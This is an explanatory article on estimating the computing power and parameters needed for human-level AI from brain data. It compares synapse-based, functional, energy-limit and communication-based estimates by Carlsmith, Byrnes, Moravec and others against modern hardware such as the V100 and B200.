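# How much computing power and how many parameters human-level AI needs: estimates from brains, insects and chess

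## What is being estimated, and in what units

The human brain is the only natural system known to do the full range of human intellectual work. For decades, people have used it to guess how large a computer would be needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI that can do roughly the same range of work. They count something in the brain, such as its cells, the connections between them, or the electrical pulses that cross those connections. They then convert the count into units that apply to computers and compare the result with machines that exist or soon will. Authors differ on how capable a system must be to qualify as AGI, so an estimate means little unless the reader knows which definition its author used.

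The human brain is a puzzling guide to how much hardware human-level AI needs. A chess program that beats every human player can be smaller, by some measures, than the brain of an insect, which makes the human brain look like a large overestimate of the hardware that thinking needs. Yet the AI systems that write, program and do research across many fields run in data centres, while a brain runs on about 20 watts, so the brain might instead be an underestimate. However, a data centre serves many users at once, and one copy of a system may occupy only a small part of it.

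### Cells, parameters and operations

A nerve cell, or neuron, has a main body, branches that receive signals, and a long fibre that carries signals away. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the fibre. The fibre's endings connect to other cells at synapses, where an arriving spike can release chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Neuroscientists often describe the size of this effect with a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of the two cells.

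An artificial neural network also consists of units and connections. Each connection multiplies the signal passing through it by an adjustable number. These numbers are the network's parameters, and they are set by training. Many estimates count one synapse as one parameter because a synaptic weight resembles a parameter. The resemblance is imperfect because brain cells also influence each other through diffusing chemicals and direct electrical contacts, and a count of synapses leaves out much of that.

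For computers, the usual unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations per second. The two are easy to confuse in print, and the resulting error can be large, since a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year.

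Older estimates use MIPS, millions of computer instructions per second. MIPS convert to FLOP/s only roughly, because an instruction may add two numbers, compare them or fetch one from memory, and a modern chip can do many sums on a single instruction. Other authors count "calculations", bits or synaptic events. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gathered estimates in all these units for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), but he says he did not investigate how the other units compare with FLOP/s. Putting figures in different units on one chart therefore assumes a conversion rate between them. The figures are rough in any case, and authors usually quote them to the nearest order of magnitude, or factor of ten. For example, 10^15 is two orders of magnitude, or a hundred times, above 10^13.

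### Running a system, holding it and training it

"The compute needed for AGI" can refer to the speed a computer needs to run the finished system, the memory needed to store it, or the total computation needed to produce it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network from the 2010s, is small enough to illustrate how much these quantities differ.

The network needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one image. According to Carlsmith's shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), people can recognise roughly ten images a second, so the network needs about 10^11 FLOP/s to keep up with a person. This is its running compute, the speed needed to operate a finished system at human pace. Storage is measured in bytes, and the network's roughly 60 million parameters take up about 240 megabytes at four bytes each. Its training compute, the total used to produce it, was about 10^19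 FLOP, which is a billion times what it needs to label one image, or enough to label ten images a second for about three years.

Training takes so much computation because it consists of running the system repeatedly and adjusting its parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from the AI company DeepMind, played 4.9 million games against itself in training, and a bigger version played 29 million. A computer that can easily run a system may therefore be far too slow to train it.

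Memory can be the tighter limit even when a computer is fast enough. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store all the synaptic weights in his simulation of a brain. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step, which took more arithmetic but less storage. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can fetch from its memory, also matters because a chip sits idle while it waits for data. Brains seem to be less limited by bandwidth because they keep long-term memory and computation in the same place, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone pointed out to Carlsmith.

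Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and bandwidth, and estimates only how many operations per second the work then takes. This makes the question tractable, but to know whether an actual computer would be sufficient, one also has to check its memory and bandwidth.

### Enough, the least, or an "equivalent"

A claim that the brain corresponds to some number of FLOP/s could mean at least three things, which Carlsmith distinguishes with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists. If it is made of bricks and you count 100,000, you know that 100,000 are enough and that the minimum is no higher. You don't know how much lower the minimum might be, because you studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building.

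A brain-based figure, if the conversion behind it is sound, shows how much would suffice. A more efficient design might need far less, and we can't tell how much less from the brain alone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, however, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If so, the brain's size would also be evidence about the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, and it would be hard to test without knowing the best possible method for such a task.

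The word "equivalent" is common in this literature, but it is unclear unless the writer says what must match. Asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, for example, has no answer until someone specifies what the bricks are supposed to match. For brains, "equivalent" can mean the operations needed to do the same tasks by any method, which is again the minimum. It can also mean the operations needed to do them in a brain-like way, and that number depends on how brain-like the method must be. A model that copies single molecules will give a hugely different number from one that copies only the division of labour between the two hemispheres. Finally, it can mean the operations used by a program that human researchers could realistically find. This is closest to what a forecaster wants, but estimating it also requires a view on how research will go.

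Carlsmith offers a good test for any proposed meaning of "equivalent", which is to apply it to a computer chip and see whether it gives the chip's real speed. The V100, a graphics card, performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. If "equivalent" means the computing power needed to simulate the card transistor by transistor, the answer is far above 10^14. If it means the least computing power that would produce the same results, the answer may be below 10^14, since the card may be running a wasteful program. Both meanings therefore fail the test on hardware that engineers understand completely, and a brain has no official rating to check an estimate against.

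The estimate also depends on which tasks the computer must be able to perform. Carlsmith looks for a speed at which a computer with the right program could perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. His examples include writing code for a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week, and earning a perfect score on fresh problems from the Putnam mathematics competition within six hours. The definition excludes consciousness and other properties that go beyond inputs and outputs. The speed also doesn't have to be enough for a "superbrain" ready to do everything any human can do. That keeps the speed estimate modest, but a machine that held the skills of many specialists might need more memory than one brain even if it ran no faster.

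### The sizes of some brains and machines

The counts used in these estimates vary widely in quality, and the fruit fly's are the best. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) used electron-microscope images to reconstruct the whole brain of one adult female fly, with all its neurons and the synapses between them. No larger brain had such a map, called a connectome, at the time.

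Sources disagree even on the number of cells in a honeybee's brain. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain*, an entry in a Harvard database, gives about 960,000 neurons, and *Arthropod spatial cognition*, a review, gives about 810,000 for worker bees. Godfrey and colleagues (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera*, give only about 613,000 brain cells. *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm for an Aerial Agent Using Satellite Imagery* states the usual figure of a billion synapses but does not measure it. The mouse's 100 million neurons come from *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, a companion to the fly map. The mouse's synapse range below is that number multiplied by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, assuming a mouse neuron has about as many as a human one.

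| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 54.5 million between mapped neurons; about 130 million detected in all | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Honeybee | about 600,000 to 960,000 | about 10^9 | Neurons: Godfrey and colleagues (low, all brain cells), BioNumbers (high). Synapses: *Insect-Inspired Navigation Algorithm for an Aerial Agent Using Satellite Imagery* |
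| Mouse | about 10^8 | 10^11 to 10^12 | Neurons: *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*. Synapses: neurons × 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Human | about 8.6 × 10^10 | 10^14 to 10^15 | Carlsmith |

The number of connections in a fly's brain depends on what is counted. The lower synapse figure, 54.5 million, covers only connections whose two ends both lie on mapped neurons, and the higher one, 130 million, covers everything the software detected. Two neurons often share several synapses, so counting connected pairs instead gives about 15 million. Estimates based on the fly's connections can therefore start from numbers nearly an order of magnitude apart, before any conversion into computer terms. The neuron count also depends on the method. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, broke up the tissue, counted cell nuclei and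 got about 199,000 neurons, over 40 per cent more than the map shows.

Human totals are even less certain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* notes that they vary with the person, the brain region and the counting technique. It multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron, then halves the product to avoid counting each synapse twice, once for each cell it connects. Halving is correct only if "synapses per neuron" covers all of a cell's synapses, not just the incoming ones. A mistake here changes the total by a factor of two, which is small compared with the tenfold range in the synapse count itself. Volume is a poor substitute for counting, because the fly has 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre and mammalian cortex has less than one.

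For comparison, Carlsmith used hardware available in 2020, the V100 card at about $10,000 and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion and performs about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Cards have since become more than ten times faster. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre card of the generation announced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in AI and holds a little under 200 gigabytes. A data centre with 100,000 of them, a scale that the largest AI companies have reached, has about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and nearly 20 petabytes of memory. These are peak speeds, and real programs reach only part of them. The B200 can fetch about 8 terabytes per second from its memory, so it must perform some 500 operations on every 16-bit number it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Storing Izhikevich's 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights would take more than 50,000 B200s.

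### Why the answer matters

The computing power required determines who could run a human-level system. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, which Carlsmith thinks more likely than not, the system would need only half the peak speed of one B200, which small companies and many individuals could afford. At 10^17 FLOP/s, it would need 50 cards, which a firm or university could buy. At 10^21 FLOP/s, a single copy working at human pace would need half a million cards, which only a few companies and governments could afford. Rules that control access to hardware make sense if the requirement is 10^21 FLOP/s, but would be much less effective if it is 10^15.

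The number also bears on when such a system could appear, though less directly than early forecasters hoped. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the growth of computer power and paid close attention to the date when it would reach the level of the human brain. Both knew that hardware does nothing without software, and gave further arguments for expecting the software to follow. The roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that software can lag behind. It has 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has existed since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of computing speed can hardly be the main reason.

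The brain may show how much computing is enough for human-level AI, but it does not show the minimum, which a forecaster would need in order to say "not before this date." Once computers have enough power, the date depends on how soon someone finds the right program. In machine learning, finding the program largely means training it, which involves running it an enormous number of times. Open Philanthropy wanted a figure for the brain's speed mainly because its analyst Ajeya Cotra was using such figures to estimate what training would cost and when anyone could afford it.

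## Counting the brain's operations from its synapses

The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the signals that cross its synapses each second and assign each one a cost in FLOP. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method and puts more weight on it than on any other. At its core is one multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes reaching each synapse per second × FLOP per arriving spike

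Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per event, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Middle values of 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per event give about 10^15 FLOP/s.

The method counts signals between cells because whatever happens inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals it sends. A program that reproduced every cell's response to its inputs could therefore do what the brain does without simulating most of the chemistry. Most of the disagreement is about how complicated the program must be to reproduce the responses of even one cell.

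### How many synapses, and how often they receive a spike

Carlsmith's upper count of 10^15 synapses works out to about 10,000 for each of roughly 10^11 neurons. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) considers 10^14 a much better guess. He traces the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounds up several quantities and treats all neurons like the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. Byrnes has a good case, because some 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which Carlsmith notes have comparatively few synapses each.

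Assumed firing rates have caused larger errors. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used a rate that high as the average. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second and got 2 × 10^16. At Carlsmith's firing rates, the same connections would carry only 10^13 to 10^14 events per second, so Kurzweil's assumed rate made his result at least 200 times higher.

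Recordings from living animals mostly show averages between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them. Carlsmith therefore relies mainly on the brain's energy supply, which limits how often neurons can fire because every spike uses energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 under assumptions that all tend to understate the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses, so an average of 100 is very hard to believe. An average of 10 would require Lennie's result to be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, and it would raise the top of Carlsmith's range to 10^18 FLOP/s.

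The firing rate in this calculation should be averaged over synapses, because a cell with many synapses contributes more events than a cell with few. The neurons that fire fastest are small, so Byrnes prefers a rate of 0.1 spikes per second. With 10^14 synapses, he estimates 10^13 to 10^14 events per second, the lower half of Carlsmith's range.

### What one arriving spike costs

In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. A computer can do this with one addition, which gives the figure of 1 FLOP. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, because one study found that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information and another source puts the useful resolution of a cell's voltage at 6 to 7 bits.

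In a real synapse, the voltage change builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and sometimes a spike arrives and the synapse releases no chemical. Rahul Sarpeshkar, who designs brain-inspired circuits, allowed 40 FLOP for the rise and fall alone. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers this with some margin, but nobody has measured the number. Carlsmith started from 1 FLOP and observed that a hundredfold margin would cover the complications he knew of. He describes his low and high values as neither principled nor fully independent, so the range from 10^13 to 10^17 is not a statistical confidence interval.

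The total also depends on when operations are counted, and this choice can change it more than any of the three factors. Carlsmith counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, so even at 1 FLOP per update the total starts at the top of Carlsmith's range. Counting operations only when spikes arrive seems reasonable for signalling, because a synapse that receives nothing passes nothing on. It is less clearly right for learning, since a synapse's internal state may change between spikes.

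### The cost of deciding when to fire

A simulation must also compute from each neuron's inputs whether it fires, and this can take as much computation as all the synaptic events together. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but this is roughly offset because the simulation may have to update each neuron every millisecond, while a typical synapse receives a spike once every one to ten seconds.

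The cost depends on the model of the neuron. The table multiplies the cost of several models by 10^11 neurons.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the simple threshold rule common in artificial networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model, two equations that reproduce many observed firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, which tracks several ion currents but ignores the cell's shape | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
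| The deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 2 × 10^7 | 1 ms | 2 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith uses the ReLU and Hodgkin–Huxley rows as the low and high ends of his range, which is again 10^13 to 10^17. He thinks Hodgkin–Huxley is more than the brain's tasks require, and expects many computational neuroscientists to agree. The numbers would fall if a program could collect a cell's inputs over many steps and then work out all its spikes at once, as Paul Christiano suggested to him.

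Tests of the simple models are encouraging but limited. In one, an integrate-and-fire model, which adds up inputs until they cross a threshold, predicted about 60 per cent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell and 82 per cent of those of another cell type. The experimenters injected a random current directly into the cell body of each neuron in a dish. In a living brain, signals first pass through the dendrites, the branches that receive most synapses, so the test left out the part of the cell whose complexity is most disputed. It is also unclear how accurate the predictions must be, because neuroscientists still disagree about whether the exact time of a spike matters or only the average rate, and for most neurons they don't know what task an error would disrupt.

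### Learning and the slower signals

Learning changes the brain's synaptic weights, and an AI that matched the brain would have to update its weights too. Carlsmith uses known learning rules to estimate how much computation this takes. A Hebbian rule, which adjusts a synapse according to the activity of the two cells it joins, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the compute needed to run a network, because each forward pass needs a backward pass of about the same size. Both fit within 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event.

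Physical evidence also suggests that learning adds a modest amount of computation. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small spines that carry synapses appeared or vanished over two weeks. Over half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, so if computation scales with energy use, learning would less than double the computation needed for signalling alone. Carlsmith calls that inference naive and counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the whole estimate.

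Brains also use diffusing chemicals, electrical contacts between cells, and glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround neurons. Most of these signals are slow or reach whole groups of cells. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet of one kind of chemical messenger. Carlsmith's estimate adds no computation for these signals. This omission is hardest to defend for the electrical contacts, which act in under a millisecond and pass current continuously. If a simulation has to update them every millisecond, they would add little computation only if they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because experts treat them as minor.

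### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Adding signalling, firing and learning together gives roughly 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^13 to 10^17 because the inputs don't justify the extra precision. Taking his other methods into account, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at less than 10 per cent, which leaves a substantial chance that the requirement lies between those two figures.

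These probabilities are personal degrees of confidence. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, who disagreed. He warns that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. He found the reasons to go below his range more convincing than those to go above it.

### The case for higher numbers

The best-developed argument for a higher figure concerns dendrites, which can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, they did so five to ten times as often as the cell body. This suggests that a branch can process its inputs before passing them on, so that one neuron behaves like a small network.

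Modelling a neuron as a small network need not take much more computation than modelling it as a single unit. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP and a threshold operation takes 10. A neuron without dendrites then needs 1,010 FLOP per step. With ten branches that each sum 100 inputs and apply their own threshold, it needs 1,120, or 11 per cent more. Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the project, argued that the dendrites' tree shape limits the extra computation in general. Branches only merge on the way to the cell body, so there can't be more thresholds than inputs, and the increase is at most about elevenfold.

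The calculation assumes, however, that the program already processes all 1,000 inputs at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts operations only for spikes. If each synapse receives one spike per second, 1,000 synapses together receive an average of one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. If 100 branches must each recompute a threshold every millisecond, the computation needed for the neuron rises a hundredfold or more. The tree argument is therefore much stronger for an estimate based on time steps than for Carlsmith's.

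A 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues leads to a much higher estimate. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one pyramidal cell from the cortex, given its inputs. The network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each. By Carlsmith's count, the first layer takes 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond and the other six take 3.4 million. Counting each step as two FLOP, that is about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one cell, or 2 × 10^21 for 10^11 cells. When the researchers removed the effect of one type of receptor, called NMDA, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the difficulty came from that one known mechanism.

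The result shows that a single cell's response can be complicated, but it is a poor measure of how much computing the cell does for the brain. The networks imitated a simulation of uncertain accuracy. The researchers described their network as an upper limit and thought a smaller one probably exists. They also trained it to match the cell's voltage and the timing of individual spikes, and the brain may not depend on either that closely. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though the hurricane can't do the supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test in which a real neuron is taught a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure, but Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

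Learning could raise the figure too. Synapses contain intricate molecular machinery that is poorly understood. One review suggests that chemical processes perform about a million "computations" per second in each neuron, or 10^17 per second for the brain, though nobody knows how many FLOP such a computation is worth. Theorists also have a more specific reason to propose complicated synapses, which is that a synapse with a single weight either changes easily and loses old memories or resists change and learns slowly. A model by Benna and Fusi avoids this by giving each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which takes perhaps 2 to 30 times as much computation. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist, argued that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let current through a cell's membrane. Ion channels greatly outnumber synapses, so estimates of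 the computation needed for learning might have to start from a much larger count.

These possibilities are correlated. A brain that relied on elaborate chemistry in its synapses would probably rely on elaborate dendrites as well, so the many ways the estimate could be too low should raise it less than they would if they were independent.

### The case for lower numbers

Byrnes asks what an AI would need to do science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, a few years after people learn how to build one. He starts from 10^13 to 10^14 synaptic events per second and allows 1 FLOP for each. He cites work in which dendritic spikes amount to a few logical ANDs and ORs, which would take even less than 1 FLOP, though he suspects that dendrites do other things as well. He then argues that the estimate should be much lower, because running an algorithm directly takes less computation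 than simulating the parts of a machine that runs it.

His example is a laptop multiplying two numbers. The processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles. It can also simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip multiplies them. The answer is the same, but the laptop has to track thousands of components as they change. Someone who didn't understand calculators might study the simulation and conclude that multiplication needs a very powerful computer.

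In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from games consoles. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, but a programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to get his emulator to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Yet 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s played the same games well enough, using less exact emulators with fixes for particular titles. Another program simulates every transistor of very old games, and in 2011 even the fastest computers could not run the 1972 game *Pong* that way in real time.

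Byrnes proposes a discount of perhaps 100, which he gives "without justification". It would reduce his estimate to between 10^11 and 10^12 FLOP/s. The 120-fold difference in clock speed between the two PCs is weak support for this discount, because clock speed is a crude measure of work and one console is little evidence about brains. Other comparisons give very different discounts. Carlsmith applies the mechanistic method to the V100 graphics card, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and about 10^9 clock ticks per second. Counting 1 FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the card's real speed of 10^14. For a 1970s microprocessor simulated at the level of its transistors, the slowdown was about a million.

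Such a discount may apply to the brain if a synaptic event resembles the switching of a transistor, a tiny step in some larger operation. The true requirement could then be far below the count. But if the event resembles a multiplication in an artificial neural network, it is already a step of the algorithm, and little can be saved. There is some evidence that the brain uses many cells for one job. The activity of local networks with thousands of neurons can often be described with about ten variables, perhaps because single neurons are too noisy to rely on, a problem digital chips don't have. But laboratory animals usually perform simple tasks, and harder ones might use more of the network's capacity.

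Byrnes settles on 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit, which is about the speed of a high-end gaming graphics card from 2023. He had already reached this figure with 1 FLOP per event, before the discount of a factor of 100, which he keeps as a margin of safety. His position is therefore closer to Carlsmith's than the discount suggests, since 10^14 lies within Carlsmith's range, one order of magnitude below the figure that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

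### What a detailed emulation would cost

Estimates for copying a particular brain are much larger. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for whole brain emulation, a simulation faithful enough to behave like the original, at several levels of detail. They estimated 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations, 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^25 for the cell's metabolism, 10^27 for its protein complexes and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between spiking neurons and metabolism.

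Carlsmith considers these figures very rough. The entry for spiking neurons is 10^18, but the method behind the other entries gives 10^19 (10^15 synapses × 10 FLOP each × 1,000 steps per second). Much of the gap between 10^18 and Carlsmith's 10^15 comes from updating every synapse a thousand times a second, and little of it comes from biology.

The high levels include so much detail because we don't know which details matter. An emulator that includes everything doesn't need a theory of how the brain works, just as the transistor simulator can run *Pong* without a description of its rules. The computing power that a working emulation uses is again only an upper limit on what is needed. For example, the detailed neuron model that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated ran some 2,000 times slower than the network that replaced it, and even that network may be larger than necessary.

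### The energy limit

Landauer's principle allows a check that does not start from synapses. Under this principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, this minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

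An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least as many bits as one of the numbers contains. An ideal computer running on the brain's power could therefore perform at most about 10^21 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Current multiplier circuits also erase bits at intermediate steps, about 500 per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but it does not directly limit how many FLOP a computer needs to do the same work. In theory, a machine can perform almost any computation while erasing hardly anything, if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. A limit on FLOP therefore also depends on showing that the brain doesn't work this way, and the evidence for that is fairly strong. A single spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 kT of heat, and engineers have found reversible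 computers extremely hard to build even under ideal conditions. Christiano was very confident that the brain uses at least ten molecules of ATP, its chemical fuel, to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Since the brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP per second, this would put the requirement below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

If the brain performed 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, the figure from Beniaguev and colleagues, and each operation erased 8 bits, it would erase 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second, over twice what its power supply allows. Real neurons must therefore use less energy to produce their responses than such a network would use on conventional arithmetic. But a computer might still need that much arithmetic to copy them, because it can't use the cell's physics.

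Landauer's limit does not give a lower bound on the computing power needed. Anthony Aguirre argued on the forecasting site Metaculus that evolution would probably have brought neurons within a couple of orders of magnitude of the limit, which would imply a very high requirement. Byrnes replies that much of the brain's energy is not used for computing. A spike uses energy all the way along a nerve fibre, but it only carries a bit from one place to another.

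### Communication capacity

One can also compare how fast brains and computers move information. Computer designers try to balance communication and arithmetic. If the brain is similarly balanced, its communication capacity is a clue to its computing power.

Christiano loosely estimated the brain's capacity to be comparable to one V100 GPU's, or lower, which Carlsmith notes would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts used a standard benchmark of how many links per second a computer can follow in a large random network. Counting each spike through a synapse as one link, they put the brain at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP per link, and the same ratio would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

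The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith did not check either. AI Impacts' figure is also less independent of the mechanistic method than it looks, because it starts from the same synaptic events and in effect assigns more than 500 FLOP to each. That ratio reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in eight supercomputers, and evolution may have balanced them quite differently in the brain. Christiano's comparison has the same weakness, because a card with the V100's communication capacity and ten times its arithmetic speed would have made the brain look ten times as powerful.

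## Scaling up from a brain region that software can match

The functional method avoids the question of what a synaptic event is worth in FLOP. It starts from a part of the brain whose job a program can already do, takes the computing power that the program needs, and scales it up:

FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s of the program ÷ share of the brain that does the same job

If a program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to do the work of 1 per cent of the brain, for example, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^12 FLOP/s. The computing power the program needs is usually easy to work out. Most of the uncertainty is about what share of the brain's work the program does, and whether it does the same job.

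### Moravec's retina calculation

The best-known estimate of this kind is in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it better than most of the brain and because robot vision programs already did something similar.

The retina has about 100 million neurons. Its light-sensitive cells pass their signals through further layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports on one small patch of the image, and signals differences in brightness across the patch (an edge) or over time (motion). Moravec treated this output as a million detections, repeated ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so:

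1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

He took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling up by that factor gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. If one instruction is roughly one FLOP, this equals Byrnes's upper limit and lies within Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

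The result is 1,000 instructions per second for each of 10^11 neurons. Moravec admitted that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each cell. He thought the strength of the chess computer Deep Blue supported the estimate, and he used the same conversion to rate insects.

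But the program does less than the retina. Carlsmith cites neuroscientists' findings that the retina, besides detecting edges and motion, anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to changes in lighting and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. The frame rate may also be too low. People can't tell separate frames apart above about ten per second, but they notice flicker up to about 50 flashes per second, and a program that matched that rate would need five times as much computing power. The figure of 100 instructions seems more reliable, since the computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate.

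### Objections to scaling by size

The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which published the paper, also printed objections and Moravec's replies. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned Moravec's choice of fields. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they expected speed to be the bottleneck, and worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both a very fast computer and terabytes of knowledge. Detecting edges takes hardly any knowledge, so we can't estimate from the retina how much a whole brain has to store.

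Anders Sandberg, in the same commentary, objected to scaling by volume because retinal and brain tissue have different structures. He preferred to count neurons. He put the brain's count at 10^11 to 10^12, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the retina's, and concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But this factor is smaller than Moravec's, so it gives a smaller total, 10^12 to 10^13, and makes Moravec's figure one or two orders of magnitude too large. With the modern count of 8.6 × 10^10 neurons, the factor is 860 and the total is just under 10^12.

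Moravec defended scaling by size on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much energy and material as one neuron twice as large, so evolution should maximise computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. A large neuron with 10,000 synapses might compute as much as dozens of small ones.

This disagreement is about how much more an average brain neuron does than a retinal one. Moravec's estimates work out to 10 instructions per second per neuron for the retina and 1,000 for the brain, so scaling by volume assumes that a brain neuron does a hundred times as much work. That is plausible if a neuron's work depends on how many connections it has. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar puts the number of synapses in the retina at about a billion, or ten per neuron, while the brain has at least a thousand per neuron. But Carlsmith could not find the source of Sarpeshkar's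 number.

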